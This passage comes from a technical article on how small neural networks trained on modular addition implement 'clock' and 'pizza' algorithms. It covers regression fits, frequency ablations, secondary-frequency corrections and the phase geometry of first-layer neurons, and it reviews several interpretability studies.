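| α and β at frequency 17 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.42 and 0.58 |
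| α and β at frequency 44 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.42 and 0.58 |

Distance irrelevance cannot distinguish the two networks, and changing the noise level would not help. With unrelated variation of 0.3 per frequency, both score 0.86. Gradient symmetricity can also be the same for both, at 0.33, because it averages over the frequencies.

The fit to the pizza formula does differ. Without noise, the two formula fits add up to 1.81 for ideal clocks and pizzas in any proportion, so the uniform network's total of 1.90 would show that it contains something between a clock and a pizza. But if 5% of the variance in the uniform network's logits is unrelated to either formula, both fits drop to 0.90, almost the same as the 0.91 that one ideal clock with two ideal pizzas scores on both. Even with this noise, the regression still returns about 0.42 and 0.58 at all three frequencies.

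### Where the regression goes wrong

Random noise adds little error to the fit because there are 205,379 logits. The overlap of 0.81 between the two terms at each frequency makes the error in β_k 2.3 times as large as it would otherwise be, but even if the noise had as much variance as the mixed network's logits, the standard error of β_k would be only about 0.01. The errors in the pizza and clock weights tend to have opposite signs.

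The overlap is a bigger problem when researchers look only at the variance explained. At a frequency that is one-tenth pizza, adding the pizza term to the clock term improves the fit by just 0.001. Gains at different frequencies add up, so the gain of at most 0.0012 in *Grokking Can Be Steered* means ideal pizzas could supply at most about 0.6% of the variance in those networks' logits. That practically rules out a mixture with a full pizza at one of the main frequencies, but not a weak blend at every frequency. Under the standard learning rule, where clock waves explained 0.57 of the variance, every frequency could be about one-seventh pizza without the gain exceeding 0.0012. Reporting the weights and their errors for each frequency would give a tighter limit.

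Errors that depend on a − b are harder to handle than noise. For the pizza with a strong accompanying pizza, the regression returns α = 0.60 and β = 0.06, which looks like a clock. One could add a third term, cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c)), but its factor cos(w_k(a−b)) and the pizza's factor share 95% of their variation as a − b changes, so small departures from the formulas could shift a lot of weight between the two terms. Circle isolation is a better check because it can remove the circle at frequency 2k. If β_k then rises sharply and α_k falls, the apparent clock came from the accompanying pizza.

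The regression also assumes that a pizza is weakest when the inputs are half a turn apart. Zhong and colleagues trained some transformers with separate embeddings for the two inputs. In one of these, a pizza network, the circles for a and b did not line up exactly, and on one circle the whole pattern was shifted by 10 places. If the shift were a quarter turn, the regression would give the pizza term almost no weight and indicate a clock that explained about 81% of the variance at that frequency. Fitting the shift as a free parameter would correct this.

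### What removing a frequency adds

A regression only describes the logits. Removing one frequency from the embeddings and rerunning the network directly tests which parts of the network produce them.

Removing any one of the three frequencies from the noiseless mixed network leaves its accuracy at 100%, so accuracy alone reveals little about which algorithm was removed. The change in the correct logit is more informative. Removing a clock lowers that logit by 1 for every pair of inputs, while removing the pizza at frequency 17 lowers it by 1 when a = b but by only 0.03 when the inputs are 26 apart. In the uniform network, the corresponding drops at frequency 17 are 1 and 0.44.

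Removal also needs a control, since losing any part of the embedding may do harm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* provides one for MLPs trained at p = 31, where there are 15 possible frequencies. The researchers ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights and compared the strongest ones with random choices. These are the average accuracies for five networks trained with the standard learning rule:

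| Frequencies kept or removed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% |
| Keep only random ones | 10% | 21% | 40% | 58% |
| Remove the strongest | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% |
| Remove random ones | 94% | 83% | 62% | 44% |

The networks rely on their strongest frequencies, but removing the top two lowers accuracy by only 17 percentage points, while keeping only those two gives just 23% accuracy. Ensembling explains the difference between these results, because the remaining frequencies compensate for the missing ones. A small loss after removing one frequency therefore does not show that the network wasn't using it, so it is worth testing both what happens when a frequency is removed and what happens when only that frequency is kept.

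### Has anyone found a mixture?

Zhong and colleagues conjectured that a network could be a hybrid, using some principal components for the clock algorithm and others for the pizza algorithm. They based this on the gradual change in scores as the attention rate increased, but they did not present a trained network that works this way.

A gradual change in the average score is weak evidence for hybrids, because the average would change just as smoothly if every network were a pure clock or a pure pizza and only their proportions shifted. Individual networks with middling scores are better evidence, but they could be doing something intermediate at every frequency.

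Other wording in the same study is easy to read as a stronger claim. One version of its abstract mentions "parallel implementations of multiple such algorithms" just after describing algorithms that differ in kind. The published abstract also says that networks can learn "multiple different solutions" in parallel. The introduction and conclusion refer more narrowly to several copies of the pizza, or of one algorithm, running side by side, which is what the experiments on model A support.

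Two years later, McCracken and colleagues wrote that the study had shown that "both clock and pizza circuits could coexist within the same network". They presented the conjecture as a finding, with no new experiment in between. Anyone who cites coexistence across frequencies as established is relying on that summary or on the wording of the abstract.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a later abstract by much the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), reports that transformers with fixed attention and those with learned attention both contain pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. This combination is by depth and could hold at every frequency of a network, so it does not support the conjecture that different frequencies use different algorithms.

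The regression classifies a frequency only at the logits, so its label may not describe the first-layer neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took a pizza model and a clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined all the first-layer neurons that shared one frequency. For frequency 21 in the clock model, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation in those neurons' inputs, and the input pairs formed the same filled disc as in the pizza model. So a frequency may look like a pizza at the neurons and be much closer to a clock at the logits.

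No study published by early December 2026 appears to have classified the frequencies of many trained networks one by one and counted the mixtures. The closest studies each do only part of this. *Grokking Can Be Steered* fits both kinds of wave but reports a single gain for each network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group neurons by frequency, but they classify the shapes the groups form and total the results by layer, so their counts don't show which shapes occur together in one network. McCracken and colleagues examine what each frequency's neurons contribute to the logits in a pizza model and a clock model, but only qualitatively. It is unknown how common mixed networks are, or whether ordinary training produces them at all.

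It may be useful to examine the network at different stages of training. Zhong and colleagues isolated pairs of principal components at several points while training their transformer with full attention, and found that the pizza pattern appeared early and then faded. The pattern probably appears because attention weights start out nearly equal, so at first the network does little more than average its inputs.

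If the pairs lose the pattern at different times, the network is temporarily a true mixture, with clocks at some frequencies and pizzas at others. If they lose it together, the network is intermediate at every frequency. The published pictures come from one training run. Some of the components may not yet have formed circles, and the study gives no scores for them. Fitting α_k and β_k at each saved stage of such a run would distinguish the two cases.

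## Measuring a continuum within one frequency

A regression can place a frequency somewhere between the clock and the pizza, but it cannot explain how the network got there. Yip and colleagues explained this in detail for one network, which used fixed attention. The clock formula fits that network's logits better than the pizza formula does (98% against 86%) because the neurons' inputs contain a weak second wave. As that wave grows from zero, the output moves smoothly away from the pizza formula and almost reaches the clock formula.

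This study assigns an "attention rate" of 0 to learned attention and 1 to constant attention. Zhong and colleagues, who introduced the setting, defined the rate the other way round, and by their definition the networks in the study have rate 0.

### How the neurons compute an integral

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP doubles the midpoint's angle by running it on every possible input. That left open how several hundred ReLUs manage to do it. Yip and colleagues rewrote each neuron's input and output weights as waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. Their main network, with p = 59, uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and its weights are very regular:

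- Most neurons specialise. A single frequency supplies more than 96% of the variance in a typical neuron's input and more than 98% of the variance in its output weights. It is almost always the same frequency at both ends, so the neurons fall into frequency clusters.
- The output phase is twice the input phase. If a neuron's input wave has phase φ, its output wave has phase 2φ. At frequency 12, this rule fits with an R² above 0.99.
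- The phases spread over the whole circle. At frequency 12 the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054 radians, which implies a cluster of about 116 neurons.

A neuron with phase φ therefore receives

cos(w_k(a−b)/2) cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ),

applies ReLU, and adds the result to the logit for c in proportion to cos(w_k c + 2φ). Now line the neurons up by phase and draw a rectangle for each, with the neuron's contribution as the height and its weights setting the width. The total area approximates an integral with an exact value:

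∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

where φ runs once round the circle.

This works because the output phase is twice the input phase. With θ = w_k(a+b)/2 + φ, the ReLU depends only on θ, and the output wave becomes cos(2θ + w_k(c−a−b)). Integrating over θ leaves 2/3 times a wave that peaks at the right answer. If the two phases were equal, the peak would stay at the midpoint, which is half the correct angle.

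The factor cos(w_k(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron in the cluster, so its absolute value factors out of the integral. Its sign has no effect once the phase is doubled, and the result is the Pizza algorithm's logit.

For the main network, the neurons' actual sum differs from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size. Yip and colleagues also proved limits on the error without running the MLP on every input. The curve that the rectangles approximate never has a slope steeper than 2, which limits the error from a rectangle of known width. With an allowance for imperfect phase doubling, the limit is 48% of the integral's size at frequency 22 and 70% at frequency 12. Assuming that the neurons contribute nothing would give an error of 100%, so the limits provide some information, although they are more than ten times the true error. They serve mainly as a test of how far the explanation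 compresses the network.

*ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, drew from this the general lesson that many neurons together can produce a continuous quantity, so neurons need not act as on-off switches that detect features.

### Where the clock-like logits come from

The integral predicts pizza logits, so something must be missing from it. To find out what, Yip and colleagues used the fact that ReLU is the sum of two simpler functions:

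ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

They then computed the logits from the absolute-value half alone. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in these logits and the clock formula explained 85%, close to the 100% and 81% expected from an ideal pizza. The clock-like part of the output must therefore come through the linear half, x/2.

If each neuron had only one wave, the linear half would contribute nothing. The input wave has phase φ and the output wave 2φ, so their product averages to zero over a full circle of phases. But most neurons also have a secondary wave at twice the main frequency. Neurons at frequency 12 have a weak wave at 24, and those at frequency 22 have one at 44, which is the same cosine wave as 15 because 44 + 15 = 59.

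The secondary wave has phase 2φ + π, twice the primary phase plus a half turn. Apart from the half turn, which only reverses the sign, it is in step with the neuron's output wave, so the contributions no longer cancel. If the secondary wave were as large as the primary one, it would add

−(π/2) cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c))

to the logits. This has the same form as the accompanying pizza's contribution, and it likewise supports the right answer for nearly opposite inputs.

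A linear function cannot combine a with b. It can only add something that depends on a to something that depends on b, and the correction does have that form, because

2 cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(c−2a)) + cos(w_k(c−2b)).

Because the correction has a minus sign, it acts as one vote against the candidate 2a and one against 2b. On the twelve-hour circle with inputs 8 and 2, both candidates are 4, directly opposite the right answer, 10.

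They are also the candidates that a pizza wrongly favours. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved this for networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. If the neurons cover every frequency equally and their phases balance, the logits have one peak at the right answer and two peaks half as high, at 2a and 2b. The absolute value gives a milder version. Expanding the pizza's factor into waves gives

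|cos x| = (2/π)(1 + (2/3) cos 2x − …), with x = w_k(a−b)/2,

and the cos 2x term produces waves centred on 2a and 2b, each one third as strong as the wave centred on the right answer. The secondary frequency subtracts from those two waves.

This also reconciles two results that seem to conflict. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles of their pizza network, model A, each one fitted the pizza formula at 99%, with no sign of a clock. In a fixed-attention network, a neuron's input is a weighted sum of embeddings, so a wave at frequency 2k in a neuron must come from a circle at 2k in the embeddings. Isolating the main circle removes that second circle and, with it, the correction. The accompanying pizza, seen in the embeddings, and the secondary frequency, seen in the neurons, are therefore very probably the same thing.

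### How many networks work this way

Yip and colleagues repeated much of the analysis on all 151 of their networks, which differ only in their random starting weights and in which questions they trained on. In 100 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output, leaving aside neurons dominated by a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons broke the rule. The remaining checks of the integral used the 100 clean networks:

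| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Output phase is twice the input phase (R² above 0.9 at every main frequency) | 78 of 100 networks |
| Phases roughly even (average gap larger than the standard deviation of the gaps) | 54 of 100 networks |
| Neurons' sum within 10% of the integral | 295 of 358 network–frequency pairs |

The test for even phases is lenient. Randomly placed phases would have gaps with a standard deviation about equal to the average gap, so passing shows only that the phases are spread at least about as evenly as chance would spread them. This much evenness seems to be enough, since the sums came close to the integral far more often than the phases passed the test. Among the 295 pairs that met the 10% criterion, the median guaranteed error limit was 47% of the error from assuming that the neurons contribute nothing.

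About 84% of neurons across the networks had a secondary frequency exactly twice the main one. The phase rule of 2φ + π fit those neurons with an R² above 0.9 for most combinations of network and frequency. The correction is therefore a regular feature of these networks, but its size is less certain because the comparison between 98% and 86% comes from the main network alone.

Other training set-ups produce the integral without the correction. He and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to add two inputs, with p = 23 and 512 neurons, on all possible questions. They too found doubled phases spread evenly round the circle, but their neurons' weights followed single cosine waves almost perfectly. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value after training, accuracy stayed at 100%. With a purely linear function, it fell to 4.1%, no better than guessing. The linear half of ReLU therefore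 contributed nothing useful in these networks, as the theory predicts for neurons with a single frequency. The networks used all 11 available frequencies, whereas most of Yip and colleagues' used three to five. The extra circles may have compensated for one another's weak points and left little to correct, but nobody appears to have tested that explanation.

The correction should also be absent where a network has separate weights for a and b. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained such networks at p = 97 with 256 neurons and found that the input weights were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. A square wave contains only its main frequency and odd multiples of it, so it has no component at twice that frequency. The phase rule still holds in a more general form, where the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases,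 with a correlation of 0.9986 across the neurons that had a clear frequency.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that, in a generalised version of modular addition, the phases for the different inputs are independent of each other and evenly spread. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built with such phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as neurons are added. Because the phases are independent, the neurons' weak points cancel, so there is nothing for a doubled frequency to correct.

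### From pizza towards clock in one parameter

How strong must the secondary wave be to account for fits of 0.98 and 0.86? The published studies do not work this out, but the two integrals above are enough for a calculation. Suppose that every neuron in a cluster has a secondary wave r times as large as its primary one. With x = w_k(a−b)/2 as before, adding the two contributions gives the logit

[(2/3)|cos x| − (π/2) r cos 2x] cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

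The bracket is the strength of the wave that points to the right answer. Averaging over all values of a−b gives the fit of each formula:

- clock formula: R² = (16/(9π²)) / D
- pizza formula: R² = (2(1−r)²/9) / D
- where D = 2/9 − 4r/9 + π²r²/8 is the average of the squared bracket.

The table also gives the secondary wave's share of the variance in the neurons' input, r²/(1+r²), and the pizza share, β/(α+β), that the regression on clock and pizza terms would return for the frequency.

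| r | Share of input variance | Clock formula fit | Pizza formula fit | Strength at a = b | Strength at opposite inputs | Pizza share from regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 1.0% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 0.16 | 2.5% | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.18 | 3.1% | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
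| 0.25 | 5.9% | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.39 | below 0 |

At r = 0.16, the calculation comes close to the measured fits. The neurons' inputs provide a separate check. If the primary frequency supplies at least 96% of their variance, r can be at most 0.20. At r = 0.16, the primary frequency would supply 97.5%.

The two formulas fit equally well at r = 0.10, where the secondary wave supplies only 1% of the variance in the neurons' input. Such a small wave matters this much partly because its effect on the logits grows with r, while its share of the variance grows with r². The formulas also overlap heavily to begin with, so the clock formula's fit can improve by only 0.19. Although a single wave describes each neuron almost completely, discarding the secondary frequency as noise would give the wrong logits.

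At r = 16/(9π²), or about 0.18, the two cos 2x terms cancel. This removes the largest part of the logits' dependence on a−b, along with the unwanted boosts to the logits for 2a and 2b. The clock formula's fit peaks here at 0.989, short of 1 because some finer variation remains. The strength is 0.28 for opposite inputs, 0.38 for identical ones, and 0.48 for inputs a little more than a quarter turn apart, while a clock's would be constant. This hump is characteristic of a corrected pizza, and it is visible in a plot of strength against a−b even when the overall fit to the clock formula looks excellent. Once r passes about 0.21, the strength is lower for identical inputs than for opposite ones.

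*Grokking Can Be Steered* measures how much a fit with clock waves improves when pizza waves are added. This test would largely miss a corrected pizza. The gain is 0.19 for a pure pizza but only 0.006 at r = 0.16 and 0.0006 at r = 0.18, and 0.0006 is below the largest gain the study found in its trained networks. Those networks are unlikely to contain a corrected pizza because they take their inputs side by side, but in networks that add their inputs, a negligible gain would not rule one out.

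The calculation simplifies by treating a sum over neurons as an exact integral, giving every neuron in the cluster the same r, and considering one frequency in isolation. Real clusters don't fully fit these assumptions. In the main network, for example, frequency 36 is both twice 18 and three times 12, so the neurons at frequency 12 pick up a third wave from a circle that corrects a different cluster.

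The calculation also keeps only the first-order effect of the secondary wave. It captures the wave's contribution through the linear half exactly but leaves out a small change in the absolute-value half, which grows with r² and is largest near opposite inputs, where the primary wave is weak. Evaluating the whole ReLU integral numerically at r = 0.16 gives fits of 0.97 and 0.87 instead of 0.99 and 0.86. A pizza fit of 0.86 then requires an r of about 0.17, which is still within the limit set by the neurons' inputs.

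In a trained network, measuring r in the weights is better than inferring it from the logits, where |cos x| and cos 2x are hard to separate. One takes the Fourier transform of each neuron's input weights, divides the amplitude at 2k by the amplitude at k, and checks that the phase is close to 2φ + π. The formula then predicts how the strength should vary with a−b, which can be tested against the logits.

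### A corrected pizza or a blend?

Yip and colleagues' main network uses the pizza mechanism, but its output is nearly that of a clock. The regression would give about one-fifth pizza and four-fifths clock. That accurately summarizes the logits, but no part of the network adds the two angles.

There is still an algebraic case for calling it a blend. Since −cos 2x = 1 − 2 cos² x, the correction equals a clock term of constant strength minus a term in cos² x. Yip and colleagues split it this way in an appendix and describe the constant term as a cushion for the network's performance. They also say that the cos² x term always helps, but only because they mistakenly square the correction's negative coefficient. Without the square, the term is negative and lowers the logits most for inputs close together. The split is valid algebra, but it doesn't correspond to separate parts of the network, because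 the same secondary wave produces both terms and neither can be removed without the other.

Removing parts that the network does have supports the label "corrected pizza". Without the linear half of ReLU, the logits return to the pizza formula, and Yip and colleagues note that the network would still work. With only the accompanying circles, however, model A answered just 16.7% of questions correctly. The pizza part solves the task, and the correction improves its margins. If the network were "mostly clock", one would expect most of the output to remain, in clock form, after the correction was removed.

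If the accompanying pizza counts as a separate algorithm, the network is a blend after all, of two procedures that both average their inputs. Whether to count it separately is partly a matter of convention, and the continuum has no natural dividing line. Nothing changes in the circuit at r = 0.10, where the better-fitting formula switches from pizza to clock. The clock formula is the best short description of the main network for someone who only wants to predict the logits, but anyone planning to alter the network needs to know about the pizza and its correction.

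Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that fixed and learned attention lead to the same algorithm. If they are right, a clock-like output from a network that averages its inputs would be normal, and some of the networks now classified as clocks would need to be re-examined.

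## Checking whether two mechanisms are there to be mixed

Calling a network a blend of clock and pizza assumes that trained networks contain two mechanisms that can mix. Two papers from 2025 challenge this. McCracken and colleagues argue that all networks trained on modular addition carry out one abstract algorithm, and that clocks and pizzas are versions of it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (December 2025, published at ICLR 2026) go further and argue that ordinary training never produces the clock. If they are right, a network that scores between a clock and a pizza is one variety of a single mechanism.

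### The simple-neuron model

Both papers describe first-layer neurons in the same way. Before ReLU, a "simple neuron" receives

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ′),

one wave for each input, with separate phases φ and φ′. Its output weights form a wave in c with phase φ + φ′. When φ = φ′, this is the pizza neuron with its doubled output phase. The model has no term that multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b, although the clock depends on such products.

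To test the model, McCracken and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay in a large grid, using MLPs and transformers of several depths. They then replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. A combination passed only if all ten networks stayed 100% accurate, and large parts of the grid passed. In transformers, layers after the first also needed waves in a + b. This test shows that the networks still work with the simplified neurons, which a good fit alone would not show. But perfect accuracy doesn't prove that the waves capture the whole computation, because a network with several frequencies can lose part of its computation and still answer every question correctly.

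The model also has exceptions. At p = 59, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each kind at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, and found that secondary frequencies became rarer as the networks got wider. The corrected pizzas that Yip and colleagues studied had 512 neurons, so the correction that makes their output look like a clock's may be partly due to small width. At p = 91, about a quarter of the MLPs contained some neurons that combine several frequencies, though deleting those neurons barely affected accuracy in the one network examined.

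The waves can also be square rather than cosine. Swaroop found nearly square waves in MLPs without learned embeddings, and proved that idealized networks built from square waves also reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows.

### Approximate cosets

The abstract algorithm is named after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be recovered from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers with no common factors. For example, when p = 12, the sum 8 + 2 = 10 leaves remainder 1 after division by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It leaves remainder 2 after division by 4, so it must also be 2, 6 or 10. Only 10 is in both sets. Each set is a coset, a set of numbers spaced evenly round the circle.

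Waves can pick out these sets. When p = 12, a wave of frequency 4 repeats every three numbers, so if it peaks at 10 it also peaks at 1, 4 and 7. A wave of frequency 3 that peaks at 10 also peaks at 2 and 6. The sum of the two waves is 2 at the right answer, 10, and at most 1 anywhere else.

At p = 13 there are no exact cosets of this kind, because 13 is prime, but the same two frequencies still work. A wave of frequency 4 that peaks at 10 has height 0.89 at 7 and 0, and 0.57 at 4 and 3. These five numbers form an approximate coset, a set of numbers at which the wave has similar heights. The wave of frequency 3, which also peaks at 10, has height 0.89 at 6 and 1, and 0.57 at 2 and 5. The sum of the two waves is again 2 at the right answer, 10, and the next highest sum is 1.01, at 6 and 1.

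McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies a network needs for this. Let m be the number of frequencies, chosen at random, and suppose that the right answer should lead every other candidate by at least δm with probability ρ. Their condition is

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.156 and ρ = ½ this reduces to m > ln p, which means five frequencies at p = 59 and nine at p = 4,999. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates the lead, so the formula should be read as an estimate, not a guarantee. Experiments on MLPs up to p = 4,999 and transformers up to p = 4,013 support the logarithmic growth, with logarithmic curves closely fitting the number of frequencies.

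None of this rules out blends. The definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on its size, and McCracken and colleagues point out that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about cosets, so the claim adds little once the neurons are known to be sinusoidal. The evidence about which frequencies networks prefer is also hard to interpret. McCracken and colleagues count it as support both that networks favoured frequencies giving exact cosets at p = 66 and that 100,000 runs showed no preference at p = 91, which is also composite.

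McCracken and colleagues describe pizza and clock circuits as "very different" in detail, but treat both as instances of one abstract algorithm. They compare this algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. A network with clocks at some frequencies and pizzas at others would also be an instance of the abstract algorithm, so showing that a network fits the algorithm does not rule out a mixture.

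Their work does shrink the catalog in another way. Zhong and colleagues had put looping embeddings in the "non-circular" row, but their work showed for a network at p = 91 that the loops appear when two principal components with different frequencies are plotted against each other. Plotting components of the same frequency gives circles again. Some of the networks in that row may therefore use ordinary circles, which the original plots hid by pairing the wrong components.

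### Disc and torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the more direct challenge. They treat all the neurons that share a frequency as a group and ask what shape the p² input pairs form in the space of those neurons' inputs. When each neuron has equal phases for a and b, its input is

cos φ (cos w_k a + cos w_k b) − sin φ (sin w_k a + sin w_k b).

The two brackets are the same for every neuron, and only the phase φ changes. The brackets are also twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. The input pairs therefore form a flat, two-dimensional disc, however many neurons the group has.

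If the phases for a and b differ from neuron to neuron, the group needs four numbers: cos w_k a, sin w_k a, cos w_k b and sin w_k b. The input pairs then lie on a torus in four dimensions, a doughnut-like surface made from two independent circles. Adding the two circles' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc and loses information. For example, with p = 12, the pairs (8, 2) and (1, 7) are separate points on the torus, but both map to the centre of the disc.

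The clock would put each pair at (cos w_k(a+b), sin w_k(a+b)), which matches neither shape. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues correctly conclude that the clock cannot occur under their theorem's assumptions, but the simple-neuron model already guarantees this. A wave in a + b contains products of waves in a and b, so it cannot be written as a function of a plus a function of b. The case against the clock therefore depends on how closely the neurons fit the model.

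In transformers with learned attention the fit is not exact. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few first-layer neurons also receive a wave in a + b, and they describe attention as a "weak non-linearity". A small calculation shows how such a wave can arise. Suppose attention gives a the weight ½ + εg and b the weight ½ − εg, where g = cos w_k a − cos w_k b. Compared with plain averaging, this adds

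2ε sin²(w_k(a−b)/2) × [(1, 0) − (cos w_k(a+b), sin w_k(a+b))].

The last pair of coordinates is the clock algorithm's point. Its strength is zero when a = b and greatest when the inputs are opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm fails. So learned attention could add a small clock component to the pizza algorithm within one frequency, which would be a real blend of two mechanisms.

### How closely the phases match

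A simple neuron responds most strongly when a and b are each at the peak of their own wave. If its phases are equal, those peaks fall at a = b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used this to compare architectures, recording the pair (a, b) that produced each neuron's largest activation. As a second estimate, they took the centre of mass of the neuron's activity. Two appendices report 703 networks per architecture, but one passage in the main text can be read as 703 in total.

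In MLPs that add the embeddings, the peaks fell on the line a = b. In both kinds of transformer, they fell close to the line with some spread, and in MLPs that concatenate the embeddings, they were widely scattered. The table gives the distances between these distributions, measured by maximum mean discrepancy.

| Comparison | Largest activation | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
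| Adding MLPs and fixed attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Adding MLPs and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Side-by-side MLPs and learned attention | 0.172 | 0.195 |

The main text gives 0.0237 and 0.0181 for the comparison between the two attention types, while the appendix gives 0.034 and 0.021. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but all four values are small. The difference between the attention types is still statistically detectable, with p-values of 0.0084 or less.

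Surprisingly, networks with fixed attention are closer to those with learned attention than to MLPs that simply add. The direct connection that carries b's embedding past the attention layer may explain this, since it gives the neurons a partly separate route for b and lets the two phases differ even when attention is fixed.

These distributions pool neurons from hundreds of networks. If a tenth of the neurons peak far from a = b, every network might contain a few such neurons, or a tenth of the networks might consist entirely of them. Individual networks might also have discs at some frequencies and tori at others. Telling these cases apart requires the phase differences for each frequency in each network, which the paper does not report.

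### A continuum in phase correlation

The theorem gives two outcomes, but phases can be partly correlated. Any variation in the difference φ − φ′ makes the shape four-dimensional, even when the two extra dimensions hold too little variance to matter. The share of the variance that lies in the disc's two directions is more informative. For simple neurons of equal strength, that share is (1 + C)/2, where C is the average of cos(φ − φ′), so it is 100% when the phases are equal and 50% when they are independent. In the independent case, each of the four directions holds a quarter of the variance, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in the side-by-side MLP they examined.

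The same number controls the logits. A phase difference moves the point where a neuron is weakest, so averaging over neurons partly fills in the pizza's weak spot. If the differences are symmetric around zero, the strength of the wave in a + b is proportional to

1 + (2/3) C cos(w_k(a−b)) + smaller terms.

The table shows this for normally distributed phase differences, with the neurons' phases otherwise spread evenly around the circle. The last column gives the strength for opposite inputs as a fraction of the strength at a = b.

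| Standard deviation of φ − φ′ | Variance in the disc's directions | Clock formula fit | Pizza formula fit | Relative strength at opposite inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30° | 94% | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 60° | 79% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 90° | 65% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Independent phases | 50% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

This path runs from the pizza's logits to the clock's without multiplying inputs, and it differs from the path through secondary frequencies. A strong secondary frequency produces a hump, whereas spreading the phases makes the strength fall steadily from a = b to opposite inputs. Isolating the main circle also distinguishes the two, because it removes a secondary frequency but leaves the phase differences.

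The disc and the torus each describe a whole group of neurons, so a network halfway along this path is not a mixture of disc neurons and torus neurons. "Partly correlated phases" would describe it more accurately than "half clock, half pizza", even though the logits might fit both formulas well.

### The disc in a published clock

One could object that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used networks with 1,024 neurons and trained them on 90% of the questions, while Zhong and colleagues used 512 neurons and 80%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained their learned-attention networks with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of their fixed-attention ones, so differences between the two types could come from these settings rather than from the attention.

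McCracken and colleagues' best answer is the disc they found in a network they had not trained, whose file they identify as model B, the standard example of a clock. Its neurons at frequency 21 were also most active near a = b. The disc holds more than 99% of the variance, which by the formula above means that the phases for a and b typically differ by less than about 11°. On this evidence, the first layer looks like an almost pure pizza.

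Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in the same network's output. Model B's correct logits depend little on a − b, and its gradients are far from symmetric. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reason that if the neurons are most active near a = b, the logits must depend on a − b too, because the output weights are fixed. The corrected pizza is a counterexample, since its logits are nearly a clock's even though its neurons' inputs come almost entirely from a disc.

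There are several ways to reconcile the disc with the logits, and each runs into difficulty:

- **A secondary frequency.** If it made up the remaining 1% of the variance, opposite inputs would have about 31% of the strength of identical ones. But isolating a circle should remove it and bring back the pizza pattern, and when Zhong and colleagues isolated model B's circles, the pattern did not return.
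- **Different phases.** These would survive isolation, but the 1% limit allows a relative strength of only about 8% at opposite inputs.
- **A wave in a + b from attention.** With 1% of the variance and constant strength, this raises the figure to about 14%, which is still far from a clock's 100%.

The percentages assume that all neurons in a group behave alike, but real groups are less regular. A transformer can also send the attention layer's output past the MLP straight to the logits, and a study of the neurons would miss that contribution. The disc may also be less complete at model B's other frequencies. Nobody appears to have measured both the neurons' inputs and the isolated logits at the same frequency of model B, so it remains unclear how the network turns a disc into clock-like logits.

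The asymmetric gradients are easier to reconcile with the disc. The disc describes the neurons' inputs at the learned embeddings, while gradients describe what happens when one embedding moves slightly away from its learned position. Attention weights can respond to such a move even if they vary little among the learned embeddings. Both measurements can therefore be right, and together they suggest that attention has an effect that the disc does not show.

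### Mixing by depth

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that both kinds of transformer have a pizza-like first layer followed by clock-like later layers, which would be a blend by depth. For a one-layer network, this pattern is less significant than it sounds, because even an ideal pizza's logits contain waves in a + b. Any working network's logits must contain them, since the answer depends on the sum. In a pizza neuron, ReLU creates them: the neuron receives separate waves in a and b, and its output after ReLU includes a wave in a + b with strength proportional to |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. The same neuron can therefore look pizza-like before ReLU and clock-like afterwards.

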